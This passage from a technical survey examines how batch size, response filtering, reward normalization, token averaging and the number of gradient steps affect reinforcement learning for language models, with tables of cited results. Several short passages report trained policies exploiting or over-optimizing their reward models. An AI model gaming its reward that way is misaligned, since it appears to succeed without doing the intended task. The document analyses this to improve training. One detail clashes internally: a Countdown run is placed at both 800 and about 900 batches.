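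Large groups had a less favorable result with a small model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, with either 5 or 64 responses per prompt. Both reached similar final accuracy. The policy learned more from each prompt with 64 responses, but it needed much less computation with 5, especially on hard problems. The learning rate and all other settings were the same for both. By the square-root rule, a batch 12.8 times as large should have had a learning rate about 3.6 times as high, so part of the disadvantage of using 64 responses may come from updates that were too small.

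The main evidence for learned reward models is older and comes from *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), which trained the 9-billion-parameter GLM4 using PPO with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt. Its reward model learned from both human preferences and answers marked right or wrong. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of responses from one to four. With 16, the reward rose faster during training, but the score dropped markedly on AlignBench, which tests how well answers suit people's preferences. This looks like over-optimization of the reward model.

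The experiment does not isolate the effect of group size, because the number of prompts stayed fixed and the batch grew with the number of responses. The run with 16 responses per prompt had 16 times as much data as one response per prompt would give, for the same number of gradient steps. Even so, the experiment shows that a more accurate gradient also follows the reward model's errors more accurately, a danger that the mathematics experiments largely avoid.

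### Batch size with preference rewards

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) includes the most direct test of PPO's batch size on human preferences. Its ablation compares a batch of 64 with a large batch, for which the default was 512 responses in four minibatches. The chat task used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a learned reward model. The two programming tasks, APPS and CodeContest, used the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama and rewarded only programs that passed every test. The runs in both columns below used normalized advantages.

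| Task and measure | Batch of 64 | Large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, score from a separate reward model | 0.716 | 0.716 |
| APPS, introductory problems, solved within 5 attempts | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| APPS, interview problems, solved within 5 attempts | 11.4% | 14.6% |
| APPS, competition problems, solved within 5 attempts | 4.6% | 7.5% |
| CodeContest, 10 attempts | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| CodeContest, 100 attempts | 9.4% | 12.8% |
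| CodeContest, 1,000 attempts | 15.4% | 19.6% |

The larger batch helped on almost every programming measure and made no difference to the chat score. This could be because correct programs are rare. If the policy solves 2 percent of its problems, a batch of 64 responses contains no correct program 27 percent of the time, while a batch of 512 almost always contains several. A reward model gives graded scores, so even a small batch contains responses with different scores to compare.

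The ablation has weaknesses that later work avoids. Xu and colleagues list a single learning rate for the policy, but under the square-root rule a batch eight times as large needs a rate 2.8 times as high, so the large batch may have done worse than it could have. Three later studies (Li, Wang and colleagues; Li, Quan and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues) adjusted the rate and compared runs by the number of responses, but they trained on reasoning problems. The 2024 result is still the closest comparison for chat, and it suggests that a larger batch is more likely to shorten a run than to improve the answers.

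## Choosing which responses to keep and how much each counts

Many methods discard some of the collected responses before the update, because training on a response takes more memory than generating one and some responses carry little information or have an unreliable score. Even when every response is kept, how much each one counts depends on how the method rescales scores, averages over tokens and handles responses cut off at the length limit.

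### What selection does to the gradient

Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt and the reward model scores them 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.475, so the advantages are −0.375, −0.075, +0.025 and +0.425. Let $g_1$ to $g_4$ be the gradients of the four responses' log probabilities, in the same order. A step along $g_4$ makes the fourth response more likely. If we ignore the KL penalty, the choice of responses gives these results:

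| Responses kept | Average advantage | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | $-0.094\,g_1 - 0.019\,g_2 + 0.006\,g_3 + 0.106\,g_4$ |
| Best only | +0.425 | $0.425\,g_4$ |
| Best and worst | +0.025 | $-0.188\,g_1 + 0.213\,g_4$ |

The best and worst responses account for 0.8 of the 0.9 points of absolute advantage, so training on only those two keeps 89 percent of the signal with half as many responses. Each one's contribution doubles because the program now divides by two instead of four.

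The average advantage matters because of an identity. Over all the responses that the policy could write,

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0.$$

Adding a constant to every advantage leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the responses are an ordinary sample from the policy. When a rule selects which responses to keep, the constant pushes the policy toward or away from the kind of text the rule selects.

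Recomputing the average from the kept responses removes the constant. The best and worst then have advantages of +0.4 and −0.4, or +1 and −1 after dividing by the standard deviation. If only the best response were kept, its advantage would be zero and GRPO would learn nothing from it.

Picking the best of several responses improves the answer a user gets without changing the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this best-of-N sampling. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, but can train a worse policy than a less accurate one does. A rule that picks good answers for users may therefore pick poor training data.

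### Policy Filtration

Selection can also keep unreliable scores out of the update. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model's scores for programs with the programs' results on test cases. The scores were most reliable when they were high or low. In the middle range, programs with similar scores could differ a lot in how often they worked. One correct program scored low because it packed several steps into a line, while a wrong one scored high because it mixed two correct approaches in a way that was hard to spot.

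The PF-PPO method samples $N$ responses to each prompt, ranks them by score and selects among them with fixed probabilities that depend on rank. The best-worst version picks the top or bottom response with equal probability. The best-random version picks the top response half the time and otherwise picks one of the rest at random.

To choose between filters before training, they calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in true scores that a linear fit to the reward explains. They first averaged over responses with similar rewards, which makes $R^2$ higher than it would be for single responses.

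| Filter | $R^2$ before PPO | $R^2$ after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.886 | 0.876 |
| Best only | 0.454 | 0.431 |
| Best-random | 0.922 | 0.916 |
| Best-worst | 0.952 | 0.946 |

Part of this pattern would appear even if the reward model were equally reliable everywhere, because $R^2$ rises when scores are more spread out. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with equal error at every level, and the unfiltered $R^2$ is 0.886. Taking the best and worst of five responses would then raise $R^2$ to about 0.93, and taking only the best would lower it to about 0.78. The measured $R^2$ is far below this estimate for best-only, but only slightly above it for best-worst. The table is therefore weaker evidence for the reliability of extreme scores than it first appears.

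Zhang and colleagues used PPO and a learned reward model to train a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write programs. The numbers below are percentages of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| DPO | 78.4 | 73.7 | 23.0 |
| BOND, which imitates best-of-N | 80.8 | 75.2 | 30.0 |
| PPO, one response per prompt | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
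| PPO, five responses, all kept | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| PF-PPO, best only | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| PF-PPO, best-worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

The fairest baseline is PPO with all five responses kept, since it separates the effect of filtering from that of sampling several responses. Against it, best-random gains 2.7 points on HumanEval and 3.2 on LeetCode. These benchmarks have only 164 and 160 problems, so each gain amounts to about five problems. The table also shows each method's best score over five passes through the training prompts. Best-only fails much more clearly, losing almost everything that PPO had gained on LeetCode. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of bad examples to learn from.

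Filtering reduces training time but not sampling time. All three PPO variants generate and score the same number of responses per iteration. PF-PPO then trains on an average of two out of every five responses, which cuts the number of forward and backward passes through the policy and critic by 60 percent.

On two sets of Chinese school mathematics problems, best-random also beat one-response PPO when a program checked the answers, by 1.7 and 0.4 points. An exact checker gives no unreliable scores, so at least part of the benefit must come from something other than avoiding them, such as having several responses to the same prompt. $R^2$ also did not predict which of the good filters would perform best. In a comparison of 11 strategies, best-random had the highest HumanEval score, but its $R^2$ of 0.841 (the paper gives 0.922 elsewhere) was below the 0.886 for PPO with all responses kept.

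High scores are also less reliable on open-ended tasks, where Shen, Liu and colleagues found that many top-scoring responses exploited the reward model. Filtering for the highest score on these tasks would therefore favor responses that exploit the reward model.

### Treating filtered samples as ordinary ones

PF-PPO passes the filtered responses to PPO as if the policy had written them in those proportions. Let $q$ be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that score lower than response $y$. With best-worst filtering, $y$ then counts

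$$w(y) = \frac{N}{2}\left(q^{N-1} + (1-q)^{N-1}\right)$$

times as much as it would in an ordinary sample. For five responses, this weight is 2.5 at either extreme and 0.31 in the middle. The expected gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[w(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $A$ is the advantage. Dividing by $w$ would restore the ordinary PPO objective, but it would also undo the filtering. Zhang and colleagues instead state a new goal, which is to maximize the expected reward of the filtered policy. Their update does not follow the gradient of that goal exactly either. The weight depends on how a response ranks among the policy's other responses, so it changes as the policy changes, and the update leaves out the term for this.

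The bias can reverse which style of response training favors. Suppose the policy uses two styles equally often. The safe style always scores 0.5. The risky one scores 0.9 a fifth of the time and 0.3 otherwise, for an average of 0.42. Ordinary training makes the risky style less common. With best-random filtering and five responses, the rare 0.9 often ranks first and counts heavily, while most of the 0.3s are dropped. The advantages of the risky responses, weighted by how often each is selected, then add up to +0.019 instead of −0.020, and the policy shifts toward the style with the lower average. This may help if the 0.9 responses are really better and the policy can learn to repeat them, but if the reward model scored them too high by mistake, the filter speeds up over-optimization.

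In the programming experiments, PF-PPO reached about the same reward as PPO trained on all responses, but it solved more problems, so the bias did no visible harm there.

### Down-sampling by reward variance

*Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) selects responses mainly to save time. When training a 3-billion-parameter model on eight A100 GPUs, the update step ran out of memory above 32 responses per GPU, but the sampling time per token kept falling up to 512. Their method, PODS, therefore samples $n$ responses to a prompt and trains on the subset of $m$ whose rewards have the largest variance.

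The subset with the highest reward variance always consists of some of the highest rewards and some of the lowest, because replacing a selected below-average reward with a lower one, or an above-average reward with a higher one, never lowers the variance. After sorting the rewards, the program therefore only has to compare $m+1$ ways of splitting the selection between the top and the bottom, rather than try every subset. For the scores 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the best pair is 0.1 and 0.9, and the best three add 0.4. If every reward is 0 or 1, taking half from the top and half from the bottom is always optimal.

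With right-or-wrong rewards, this rule changes the direction of the gradient less than one might expect. If a share $\hat p$ of the responses is correct, GRPO's gradient for the prompt, before clipping and for responses of equal length, is

$$\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\,\big(\bar g_{\text{correct}} - \bar g_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where each $\bar g$ is an average over the correct or the wrong responses. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) derives the squared length of this gradient for a selected subset. Suppose 8 of 64 responses are correct. The factor in front is 0.33 for the full group and 0.5 for a subset with 8 correct and 8 wrong responses. If the program picks the wrong ones at random, the expected direction stays the same and the gradient is 1.5 times as long. A prompt that the policy solves half the time has a factor of 0.5 either way. Down-sampling therefore gives hard and easy prompts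 more influence relative to medium ones. It also adds noise, since 8 wrong responses now stand in for 56.

Xu and colleagues tested PODS with GRPO on mathematics and chemistry questions with rule-based rewards, using models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. PODS reached 99 percent of GRPO's peak accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast. In the four single-GPU settings, PODS chose from a larger pool of responses than ordinary GRPO, which sampled only as many as it trained on. The two multi-GPU settings give a cleaner comparison because both methods sampled 512 responses per prompt. PODS trained on 128 of them and was 1.7 times as fast in each setting.

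In one of the single-GPU settings, they also compared rules for selecting responses. Throughout training, keeping the set of responses with the maximum variance in reward worked better than keeping a random set, a set with evenly spaced rewards, or the responses with the highest rewards. Accuracy barely depended on how many responses were kept until that number fell to about four. They recommend keeping between a quarter and a half of the responses.

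Accuracy was also higher when the program normalized the advantages after selecting responses rather than before. The example with 8 correct responses out of 64 suggests why. If the program normalizes over the full group, correct responses have an advantage of +2.65 and wrong ones −0.38. A balanced subset then has an average advantage of +1.13, so the update raises the probability of the selected text in general. Normalizing after selection gives correct responses +1 and wrong ones −1, which average to zero.

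### Later tests and corrections

*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with plain GRPO, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For dialogue, a learned reward model scored the responses in training, and another language model judged the results on a scale from 0 to 1. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For the last column, the researchers flipped 5 percent of the mathematics rewards at random.

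| Method | Dialogue, 1.7B | Dialogue, 4B | Math, 1.7B (%) | Math, 4B (%) | Math, 1.7B, flipped rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.835 | 0.867 | 39.8 | 54.8 | 37.0 |
| PF-PPO filter, best-random | 0.856 | 0.877 | 38.3 | 54.4 | 37.2 |
| PF-PPO filter, best-worst | 0.840 | 0.866 | 38.8 | 53.0 | 35.1 |
| PODS | 0.834 | 0.859 | 39.6 | 55.1 | 37.3 |
| GEOALIGN | 0.889 | 0.889 | 40.4 | 55.9 | 38.2 |

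Best-random helped on dialogue and hurt on mathematics. This fits the idea that filtering is useful when middle scores are unreliable, since a checker doesn't give unreliable middle scores. PODS ended close to GRPO in every column, so it did not make the final model better. It may still have saved time, which the table doesn't measure.

Best-worst filtering was vulnerable to noisy rewards. In mathematics, it lost 3.7 points when rewards were flipped, more than any other method. In dialogue, Zhou and colleagues corrupted rewards by giving below-average responses the group's highest reward and the others its lowest. Best-worst filtering lost the most when they corrupted 10 percent of the rewards, and the second most at 5 percent. These errors fall at the highest and lowest rewards, which the filter treats as reliable. Real reward models may make errors elsewhere, but a policy that learns to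 exploit its reward model produces responses with undeservedly high rewards.

GEOALIGN, which scored best in every column, identifies responses that seem to pull the policy in an unusual direction, even if their rewards are high. For each pair of responses to a prompt, it takes the difference between the policy's internal representations of the better and the worse response. After a small network processes these differences, most of them point in a similar direction. GEOALIGN averages them, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap in reward, and replaces the responses that deviate most from this average with other responses to the same prompt. Its developers ran the comparison, so the rankings of the older methods relative to GRPO are more trustworthy than GEOALIGN's lead.

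Some methods drop the responses with the smallest absolute advantages. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization*, show how to do this without changing the expected gradient. If the program drops response $y$ with probability $P(y)$, it multiplies the contribution of $y$ by

$$\gamma(y) = \frac{C}{1-P(y)}$$

whenever it keeps it, where $C$ is the share of responses kept. In the four-response example, 0.4 and 0.5 have below-average absolute advantages. If the program drops each of them half the time and doubles its relative weight when it stays, its average contribution is the same as before. The price is more noise. The correction also requires every response to have some chance of staying, which rules it out for methods that always discard the middle. The proof in *CoDistill-GRPO* (2026), which trains on the top and bottom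 halves of a ranked group's extremes, accordingly assumes that the program skips down-sampling.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with five responses per prompt. On six benchmarks, the 4B model averaged 36.8 percent with their method, 33.4 with GRPO and 31.6 with CPPO, an earlier method that drops low-advantage responses without a correction. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction, because their method also skipped many prompts, and a method that only filters prompts scored 35.1. When they dropped half the responses but no prompts, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points and training was 1.15 to 1.39 times as fast.

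Responses can also be dropped because they are near-copies of others. *Learn from the Gap* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares responses with the same advantage by the short token sequences they share, and drops a response if it is too similar to one already kept. If the method drops many responses, it samples fewer in the next epoch. With GRPO variants on geometry problems with images, this roughly doubled training speed and raised average accuracy by about 1.6 percent. Dropping near-copies also changes the objective, because an ordinary policy gradient counts a response every time it is sampled and this rule counts it only once. That weakens the pull toward solutions the policy already produces often.

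### Normalizing rewards and advantages

Normalization keeps every response in the batch but changes how much each one counts. Dividing the four advantages by their standard deviation of 0.286 gives −1.31, −0.26, +0.09 and +1.49. If the reward model overrates the last response and scores it 5 instead of 0.9, the average score rises to 1.5 and the standard deviation to 2.03.

| Score | Advantage with 0.9 as the top score | Advantage with 5 as the top score |
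|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.31 | −0.69 |
| 0.4 | −0.26 | −0.54 |
| 0.5 | +0.09 | −0.49 |
| Top score | +1.49 | +1.73 |

The outlier's advantage hardly changes, because no value in a group of $G$ can lie more than $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations from the average. The other three advantages change much more. The response that scored 0.5 was slightly above average and is now well below it, and the difference in advantage between the best and worst of the three has shrunk from 1.40 to 0.20, so the policy learns to copy the outlier but learns almost nothing about the other responses.

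In a large batch, the limit is too high to help. If 511 responses have scores with a standard deviation of 1 and one more response scores 20 above their average, normalization gives that response an advantage of 15 and shrinks all the others by a quarter. Capping scores at 5 standard deviations before normalizing reduces the outlier's advantage to 4.9 and leaves the others nearly unchanged. Zheng and colleagues normalize and clip rewards in PPO-max, but in their tests this did not stop the slow drift in length and KL divergence.

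Large batches give steadier statistics. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that an average and standard deviation from 8 or 16 responses are noisy and add variance to the gradient, while those from a large batch add almost none.

PPO programs can also whiten the rewards before computing advantages. Huang and colleagues describe a version that adds the mean back afterward. In their summarization experiments, this produced shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often.

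The formula suggests a reason. Nearly all token rewards are close to zero, because the reward model's score arrives only at the end. Take a batch of 53-token summaries that each score 2, with no KL penalty. The mean reward per token is 0.038 and the standard deviation is 0.272. Whitening turns the final reward into 7.25 and every zero into

$$\frac{0 - 0.038}{0.272} + 0.038 \approx -0.10.$$

Each extra token now lowers the reward by 0.10, so ten extra tokens lower it as much as losing 0.27 points of the original score would. When the average score is negative, whitening favors longer text. Whitening the advantages instead avoids a direct per-token penalty.

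### Averaging over tokens or over responses

The program has to combine the tokens from all responses into one objective. It can average over all tokens in the batch, or first average within each response and then over responses. A 1,000-token response has ten times the weight of a 100-token response under the first method, and the same weight under the second.

| | Average over tokens | Average over responses |
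|---|---|---|
| Weight of each token in the short response | 1/1,100 | 1/200 |
| Weight of each token in the long response | 1/1,100 | 1/2,000 |
| Total weight of the short response | 9% | 50% |
| Total weight of the long response | 91% | 50% |

GRPO originally averages over responses, and Xu and colleagues do the same in PODS. This rule reinforces tokens more strongly in short correct responses, which teaches the policy to answer briefly, but it penalizes tokens less in long wrong responses, which encourages rambling. When most answers are wrong, as on hard problems, the second effect can dominate and responses grow longer.

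Averaging over tokens removes this discount, but a few very long responses can then supply most of the gradient, making the batch behave like a smaller, noisier one. DAPO averages over tokens because it found that averaging within each response first left repetition and gibberish in long responses barely penalized, which raised both entropy and length. The change raised AIME accuracy by only one point, from 41 to 42 percent, and DAPO describes its main benefit as stability.

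Advantage whitening can make tokens in long responses count less again, even with token averaging. Suppose each token in a 100-token response has an advantage of +1 and each token in a 1,000-token response has an advantage of −1. Over all 1,100 tokens, the mean is −0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.57, so whitening changes the advantages to +3.16 and −0.32. The two responses now have the same total influence, and each token in the long response counts a tenth as much as one in the short response. An engineer who switches to token averaging to control length should therefore check whether the program computes the whitening statistics over tokens or over responses.

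### Unfinished responses

A response that reaches the length limit without an end token has no proper score. In the summarization example, Huang and colleagues always sample 53 tokens and cut the text after the first end token. If there is none, they give the summary a fixed score of −1.

The rule works only if finished responses usually score above −1. Huang and colleagues shift the reward model's scores so that human-written summaries average zero, but individual scores vary widely. In one of their examples, the supervised model's summary scored −3.4 and the human-written one −1.7, so an unfinished response would have scored higher than either. Changing the reward model or its normalization therefore means reconsidering the penalty. A penalty far below all other scores also causes problems. It acts as an outlier in normalization, and a filter that selects the best and worst responses will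 repeatedly choose unfinished ones as the worst, so the policy learns mostly about stopping rather than quality.

Some unfinished responses come from a mistake in data preparation. Many programs use the end token to pad short texts to a common length and then exclude padding from the supervised loss. This also excludes the real end token, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their final models learned to end their summaries.

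A long mathematical argument may be on the right track when it hits the length limit, and marking it wrong then punishes good reasoning and adds noise. DAPO first left such responses out of the loss, which raised AIME accuracy from 30 to 36 percent with a 32-billion-parameter model. However, this gives the policy no reason to finish within the limit and leaves only the shorter responses in the update. DAPO therefore added a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480. Another change had by then raised accuracy to 38 percent, and the penalty raised it to 41 percent.

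Length penalties are also used with learned reward models, which often overrate long answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training a chat model, subtracts a penalty that grows linearly with length. Unlike the end-token rule, such a penalty also applies to responses that finish well within the limit, so it can shorten answers that need to be long.

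## Choosing how many gradient steps to take on each batch

After scoring a batch of responses, the program can take one gradient step and discard them, or take many steps on the same batch. Generating responses is usually the slowest part of training, so extra steps make more use of each batch. But every step moves the policy further from the one that generated the responses, and the advantages were estimated for that earlier policy.

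The summarization example takes 4 gradient steps, or inner updates, per batch. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) took 80 in *Knowing When to Ask*. They used PPO to teach models of 3 and 7 billion parameters when to call a search engine or a calculator, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. They split each batch of 1,280 responses into 20 minibatches of 64 and made four passes over them. Over 500 batches, that makes 40,000 gradient steps, about five times as many as in the summarization run, from only 640,000 responses.

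### How the ratios move from step to step

Every ratio is 1 at the first step, and the ratios spread out as the policy changes. Take a token with a stored probability of 0.20 and a positive advantage. Suppose that at each step its own gradient adds 0.05 to its log probability, and the gradients of other tokens add another 0.03. With a clip range of 0.2, the ratio moves like this:

| Step | Ratio before | Push from the token itself | Push from other tokens | Ratio after |
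|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0 | 0.03 | 1.31 |
| 8 | 1.43 | 0 | 0.03 | 1.48 |
| 16 | 1.82 | 0 | 0.03 | 1.88 |

Clipping removes the token's own contribution to the gradient from step 4 onward, but the ratio keeps rising. After 16 steps, the token's probability is 0.38, almost double its starting value. In a real run, the contributions from other tokens vary and often cancel out.

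With each new batch, the stored probabilities come from the updated policy, so the ratios start at 1 again. If a token's probability rises by 20 percent on each of ten batches, the token ends up 6.2 times as likely without any clipping. Clipping therefore weakens the incentive to move far on one batch, but it doesn't limit how far the policy moves over a whole run.

### More minibatches or more epochs

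Four steps per batch can mean using four minibatches once each or using the whole batch four times. Adam rescales each gradient, so every step moves the parameters about the same distance. If noise dominates the gradient, the gradients from four minibatches of different responses point in nearly unrelated directions, and by a rough estimate four steps move the parameters about $\sqrt{4} = 2$ times as far as one step. The gradients from four passes over the same 512 responses point in nearly the same direction, so those steps move the parameters about 4 times as far as one step.

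Splitting a batch into $K$ minibatches moves the policy about $\sqrt{K}$ times as far as a single step on the whole batch, and training for $K$ epochs moves it about $K$ times as far. The direction is about equally accurate in both cases because it comes from the same responses. Adding steps therefore acts much like raising the learning rate, and adding epochs has a larger effect than adding minibatches. This calculation leaves out clipping, Adam's memory of earlier gradients, and changes in the true gradient between steps.

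In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recommend making the minibatches smaller before adding epochs, because many passes over the same responses risk overfitting. This advice fits the estimate above. They trained language models to act over several turns in WebShop, a simulated online store, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Their ablations used Qwen3 with long reasoning, and started from 32 responses per batch and one gradient step. They publish no figures comparing smaller minibatches with more epochs.

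They also varied the number of responses per prompt while keeping the batch size fixed. PPO did best with one response to each of 32 prompts, which they attribute to the critic learning from a wider range of problems. GRPO did better with more responses per prompt, as long as training stayed stable. Using more responses per prompt limits how far GRPO can divide a small batch. With 16 responses per prompt, a batch of 32 covers only two prompts, so splitting it in half leaves one prompt for each gradient step.

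### A record of 74 runs

An appendix to *Unlocking the Critic* contains the largest collection of results on the number of steps, covering 74 PPO runs on mathematics with 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The reward came from an answer checker in some runs and from a trained critic or another substitute for correct labels in others. Starting entropy is the average over the first ten batches. A run counts as collapsed if entropy falls below 0.35 times that value, and as diverged if it rises above 1.8 times that value. With a starting entropy of 0.32, as in the paper's later runs, the limits are 0.11 and 0.58.

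| Steps per batch | Responses per batch | Runs | Collapsed or diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one | 256 to 1,024 | 29 | 23 (79%) |
| One | fewer than 1,024 | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| One | 1,024 | 25 | 0 |

Multi-step runs failed in both directions and at every batch size. Twelve of the 15 runs that took eight steps on each batch of 256 responses failed. All the examples plotted in the paper failed within 200 batches.

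The runs also differed in their starting model, response length limit (from 8,192 to 20,480 tokens), upper clip range and reward. The researchers list these differences and address two of them. The multi-step failures came from three different starting models, so one bad model can't explain them. Most early multi-step runs used an upper clip range of 0.28, but all eight that used 0.2 on both sides also failed. These checks don't account for the difference in reward. The researchers acknowledge that the runs with one step on 1,024 responses were also the ones that used their improved final reward.

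The difference between 23 failures in 29 runs and none in 25 therefore reflects the combined effects of fewer steps, larger batches and a better reward. With smaller batches, 40 percent of single-step runs still failed. All eight failed runs used a reward that the researchers later dropped, such as the critic's raw score, while all seven single-step runs with the answer checker were stable. With several steps per batch, runs failed under both kinds of reward, which is better evidence that the extra steps did harm.

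The record leaves out runs that ended before 60 batches, including all three that took 16 steps per batch. If those runs ended early because they were failing, the record understates the risk of taking many steps.

Larger gradients in the multi-step groups are weak evidence that the extra steps did harm, because smaller minibatches also produce larger gradients. Near the end of training, the median gradient norm was between 0.27 and 0.89 in these groups and 0.10 in the runs with one step on 1,024 responses. Taking eight steps on 256 responses means using minibatches of 32, and gradient noise alone should make a gradient from 32 responses about $\sqrt{32} = 5.7$ times as large as one from 1,024. The expected norm would then be 0.57, in the middle of the measured range, even if the extra steps did no harm.

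### Old data and small minibatches

Splitting a batch into minibatches means that each gradient step uses fewer responses and that the later steps use responses from an older version of the policy. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes an experiment that separates these two effects. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, using a constant learning rate and batches and minibatches of 1,024 to 8,192 responses.

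One run might split each batch of 8,192 responses into four minibatches of 2,048, while another uses each batch of 2,048 whole. Both take one optimizer step per 2,048 responses and average each gradient over that many responses. The updated policy starts generating new responses after every four steps in the first run and after every step in the second. If small minibatches were the only problem, both runs should perform equally well.

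In Mistral's experiments, when each batch was a single minibatch, the reward depended little on batch size, although training was less stable at 1,024. When a batch of 8,192 was split into more than two minibatches, the reward was lower, even compared with a smaller batch that used the same minibatch size. Mistral therefore took one gradient step per batch in its final training. This is the most direct evidence that old data does harm beyond the noise from small minibatches. However, sampling and training ran at the same time, so many responses were already somewhat old before the first step. Systems that pause training to generate each batch may be able to take more steps without the same harm.

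Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a milder effect in *RLEP*, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math and a version of DAPO without dynamic sampling. They trained on batches of 512 mathematics prompts, taking either 16 gradient steps on 32 prompts each or 8 steps on 64. With 16 steps, the policy learned faster at first, but its accuracy under majority voting later declined. With 8, its accuracy curve was smoother and ended higher. DAPO without dynamic sampling, run with 8 steps, also slightly outperformed full DAPO with 16, and each update took about 160 seconds instead of 220.

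They suggest that the number of steps matters because it changes how many samples clipping affects. More steps do give the ratios more time to leave the clipping range. But each of the 16 steps also used half as many prompts, which made its gradient noisier, and by the rough calculation above, 16 small steps move the policy about 1.4 times as far as 8 larger ones. In this setup, 8 steps worked better than 16, but the experiment can't show which of these changes was responsible.

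### Thirty-two steps with no measurable loss

Other runs took many more steps without obvious harm. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with GRPO on grade-school mathematics, using a program to check the answers. Each batch contained 256 responses, eight to each of 32 questions. The reference run took one step per batch. The others took 32 steps per batch, each on eight responses, so the policy had already changed 31 times before the last step.

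| Steps per batch | Treatment of old data | Accuracy, seed 0 (%) | Accuracy, seed 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none needed | 52.6 | not run |
| 32 | token ratios with clipping | 53.8 | 52.1 |
| 32 | one clipped ratio per response | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| 32 | no ratios and no clipping | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| 32 | token ratios without clipping | 48.0 | 46.3 |

The 32-step runs matched the single-step run's accuracy with clipping but lost between 3.5 and 6.3 points without it. Even with clipping, the extra steps brought no measurable benefit, since those runs took 2,560 gradient steps to reach the accuracy that the single-step run reached in 80. Each run lasted only 80 batches, and the single-step run used one seed, so the comparison could miss a difference of a point or two.

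Hou's ordinary single-step run also raises a doubt about the entropy limits in the 74-run record. Its entropy fell from 0.72 to about 0.11, or 15 percent of its initial value, within 120 batches. The record's definition would almost certainly count this as a collapse. Yet accuracy peaked at batch 150 with one seed and at batch 200, the end of the run, with the other. Some of the 23 runs recorded as failures may therefore still have been learning. Determining which of two policies is better requires testing their answers, because the entropy limits show only that the policies behave differently.

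The comparison without clipping matches the results of Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* They split the gradient for one token into its parts:

$$c_t\,\rho_t\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

The factor $c_t$ is 0 when clipping applies and 1 otherwise. The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for the fact that an older policy chose the token. One experiment removed each factor in turn while training the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GRPO on the Countdown arithmetic game, with two gradient steps per batch. Training remained stable without $\rho_t$, and the model learned almost as well, but removing $c_t$ made training unstable.

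Leaving out the correction $\rho_t$ matters little when the ratios are close to 1. If they all lie between 0.8 and 1.2, it changes each token's weight by at most 20 percent, whereas clipping removes a token's whole weight.

Clipping mattered less in a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. After 300 batches, that version reached a reward of 0.74 with clipping and 0.73 without it. Zhang, Kim and colleagues attribute this to the version's smaller updates. Clipping therefore matters more when each batch changes the policy more.

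The paper also tested 8 and 16 steps per batch using ordinary GRPO with clipping. Neither run collapsed, but the final reward was 0.72 with 8 steps and 0.66 with 16. Entropy in the 16-step run ended at 2.21, which the paper describes as inflated. These results look more like a gradual loss of quality than a sudden breakdown.

### Single-step runs that collapsed late

Taking one gradient step per batch avoids training on old data, but clipping then has no effect because every probability ratio is still 1. Zhang, Kim and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown with one step per batch of 1,024 responses. The reward rose at first but collapsed before the end of the 800-batch run, by which time the policy had moved far from the reference model. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math also deteriorated sharply late in single-step training on mathematics problems.

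The Countdown run's reward fell to zero at around batch 900 despite a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. That weight is 50 times smaller than in the summarization example, and no other weight was tested in this setting, so the result is little evidence of whether a normal RLHF penalty would prevent such a collapse.

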